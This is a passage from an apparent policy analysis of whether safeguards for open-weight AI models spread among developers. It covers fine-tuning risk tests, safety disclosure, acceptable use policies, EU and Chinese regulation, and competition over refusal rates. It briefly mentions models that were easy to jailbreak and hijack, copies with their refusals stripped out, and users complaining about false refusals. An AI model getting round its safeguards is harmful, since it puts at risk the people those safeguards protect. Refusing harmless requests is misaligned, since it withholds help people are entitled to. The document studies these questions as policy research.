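| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Hacking ability with and without its safety measures | Unclear |
| Mistral, Large 4 (October 2026) | Refusal rate for malicious cyber requests | Unclear |
| Amazon, Ergo (December 2026) | Unclear | Unclear |

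"Unclear" means that accounts of the release mention no such test, although the developer's full documentation may include one. Casper and colleagues stress that "not mentioned" doesn't prove that a developer did nothing. For example, they found no mention of safer training data in R1's documentation, but in a disclosure quoted by Stanford CRFM, DeepSeek says it filters out hate speech, pornography and violence.

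GLM-5.2 is the clearest evidence that other developers are not copying OpenAI's safeguards. Z.ai released it ten months after gpt-oss, when OpenAI's method was public and gpt-oss was very popular, but CAISI found that Z.ai had published no safeguard results.

Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral disclosed information about hacking later in 2026, but each measured something different. Mistral's refusal rate doesn't measure what a copy without refusals could do. Moonshot's comparison is closer to OpenAI's test because it measures the hacking ability that remains, but it doesn't show how much more an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

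*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon assessed a closed model using its existing procedure for severe risks. Such an assessment would arguably matter more for Ergo, because Amazon can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

OpenAI's approach has caught on more clearly among people who write guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessing the worst an open-weight model could do requires examining it under malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues call such tests a necessary step before an open release and cite OpenAI's as an example. In their view, models that exceed the best closed models need the most intensive testing, while those well below that level need only simple checks. A small model like Nemotron Nano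 2 could therefore do without OpenAI's full procedure.

### What buyers seem to expect

Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between safety documentation and popularity among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They counted safety-related words in each model's documentation, and the counts explained less than 1% of the variation in downloads. If customers wanted evidence of safety, the models with more safety documentation should have been more popular.

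The developer's identity mattered much more. Meta and Google used many of these words, whereas Qwen models had few, even though they were the most common choice for fine-tuning. Documentation for DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss models ranged from sparse to fairly detailed.

Word counts are a crude measure, since a stock warning that a model "may generate harmful content" adds words but little information. All 500 models were also already popular, so the study can't show whether good documentation helps an obscure model become popular. But if many developers were choosing models based on their safety documentation, some relationship would probably have appeared.

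Disclosure hasn't improved across the industry either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers of open and closed models out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may be due to new questions and the addition of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. François and colleagues similarly say that where regulation is still unsettled, companies often adopt safety measures because they fear for their reputation. That fear can lead companies to adopt a minimum set of measures but gives them little reason to do more.

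### Acceptable use policies

An acceptable use policy lists what people may not do with a model, such as develop weapons or commit fraud. Longpre and colleagues found that models whose licences included such a policy had 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. That share should have risen if buyers or developers had come to expect more protection.

They also say that open-use licences, which allow almost any use, are in steep decline, but their own table shows the share of these licences rising from 54.1% to 55.1% between 2023 and 2025. The share of models with no documented licence rose from 29.5% to 31.2%. Licences that require attribution did become more common, but requiring users to credit the developer doesn't restrict harmful use.

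Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy and 61.4% had a permissive licence. The 21.2% excludes Qwen models, which made up another 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including Qwen would raise the share to about 40%, although many of its users have probably never seen the policy.

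A policy is hard to enforce even when users have seen it. The Apache 2.0 licence gives people broad rights to use and change a model, which conflicts with a separate list of forbidden uses. Chae and colleagues add that American courts are often sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Meta avoids some of these legal problems by making the policy part of Llama's licence, but it still can't see what people do with their copies.

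Z.ai tried a narrower approach with GLM-5.3. Its licence allows commercial use and fine-tuning, but requires a security review before a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue offers the model to outside customers, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Reviewing a very large host could protect many people, but the licence doesn't require a review of small hosts, and a criminal would probably prefer a small host with no filters.

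### European and Chinese rules

Regulation could spread safeguards even if customers don't care about them. The EU AI Act exempts developers from some documentation duties if they publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity and evaluate the models, including with adversarial tests. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out ways to meet these duties.

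A common rule of thumb shows which models reach the threshold:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion:

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

DeepSeek V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The Llama model is well above the threshold, while V3 used about a third of the threshold amount. The Act therefore wouldn't automatically have put V3 in the stricter category, even though CAISI found that models built on it were easy to jailbreak and hijack. Regulators can add a model that falls below the threshold, but the small models that account for most downloads are far below it. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train. California's transparency law has a threshold ten times higher than the EU's.

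Someone who modifies a model can also become its legal provider in the EU. Tse and colleagues explain that this happens when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals from a very capable model might qualify, but regulators would struggle to enforce the rules against an anonymous uploader.

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, the same month that OpenAI released gpt-oss, and the power to fine developers was due to follow a year later. If other developers now report more tests, they may be responding to the law rather than to OpenAI. Mistral's disclosures are especially hard to interpret for this reason, because Mistral is French.

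Chinese guidance on open models is less demanding. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. These measures are closer to an acceptable use policy than to OpenAI's tests.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 are stricter but have a different purpose. The draft would add 14 technologies to the list of banned exports and 26 to the list of restricted ones, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on key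 sensitive national data.

China's draft AI export rules exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would give open-source exports a simpler licensing process, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Exempting published weights is sensible because China couldn't recall them. However, the exemption applies regardless of whether a model has safeguards.

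The simpler process could matter more for future releases. If developers need a licence to publish restricted technology, officials could one day make safety tests a condition. The commerce ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims, but the draft's exemptions depend on how a developer shares the technology, not on how safe the model is.

### Competition to refuse less

Competition could also weaken safeguards, if users moved to whichever developer refused least and other developers then refused less to win them back. Something like this happened early on. In 2023 Mistral advertised a model with hardly any moderation, and in 2024 Meta reduced false refusals in Llama 3 after users complained about Llama 2.

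Meta and Mistral have since become more alike in their approach to safeguards. Meta aimed to reduce refusals only of harmless requests, and it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. Mistral now advertises Large 4's refusals of malicious requests as well as its usefulness to security teams, so it evidently sees demand for both.

DeepSeek's popularity shows that a developer can do well without strong refusals, even if low prices explain most of that popularity. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues' claim that companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models.

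Strict rules for some developers could also send users to others, especially users who want help with something the safeguards block, such as an attack. A team that uses a model to sort complaints has little reason to switch, so a strict developer could keep nearly all of its customers while most of the misuse moved to a rival's model. For hobbyists, it is even easier to keep the model they like and download a copy with the refusals removed. A rule that applies only to the original developer would not stop users from doing either.

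### Why Z.ai and Moonshot did more in 2026

The best evidence of improving practice comes from two Chinese companies. One of them, Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened its online service more widely, and published the weights last. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights. Concordia isn't neutral, since it wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, but the staged release was still a real change from GLM-5.2, which came out only two months earlier.

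Z.ai probably wasn't imitating gpt-oss when it gave trusted security organisations early access. OpenAI's main innovation with gpt-oss was the fine-tuning test, and Z.ai isn't known to have run one. The early access looks more like what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, a closed model. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that developers of open and closed models often adopt risk practices from each other.

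Stronger hacking ability and government attention fit the timing better than the popularity of a safer model does. CAISI pointed out in July that results for GLM-5.2 were missing, and Z.ai released the more capable GLM-5.3 in August. British and American testers also published their findings on Kimi K3 in July, and Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced the next version's hacking ability. A safer model's popularity need not have influenced either company, although either may have learned from other developers' methods.

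On this evidence, public scrutiny of dangerous abilities has changed developers' behaviour more than the example of a popular model with good safeguards. Developers have copied each other most on guard models, which customers find useful. Regulation could eventually have a larger effect because it doesn't depend on customers' preferences, but the European rules are too new to judge and the Chinese rules require little testing.

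In November 2026, Z.ai put its name to a framework under which developers should test a model by fine-tuning it for harm before they publish the weights. If Z.ai reports such a test for its next open model, that will be the clearest sign so far that OpenAI's practice has spread.
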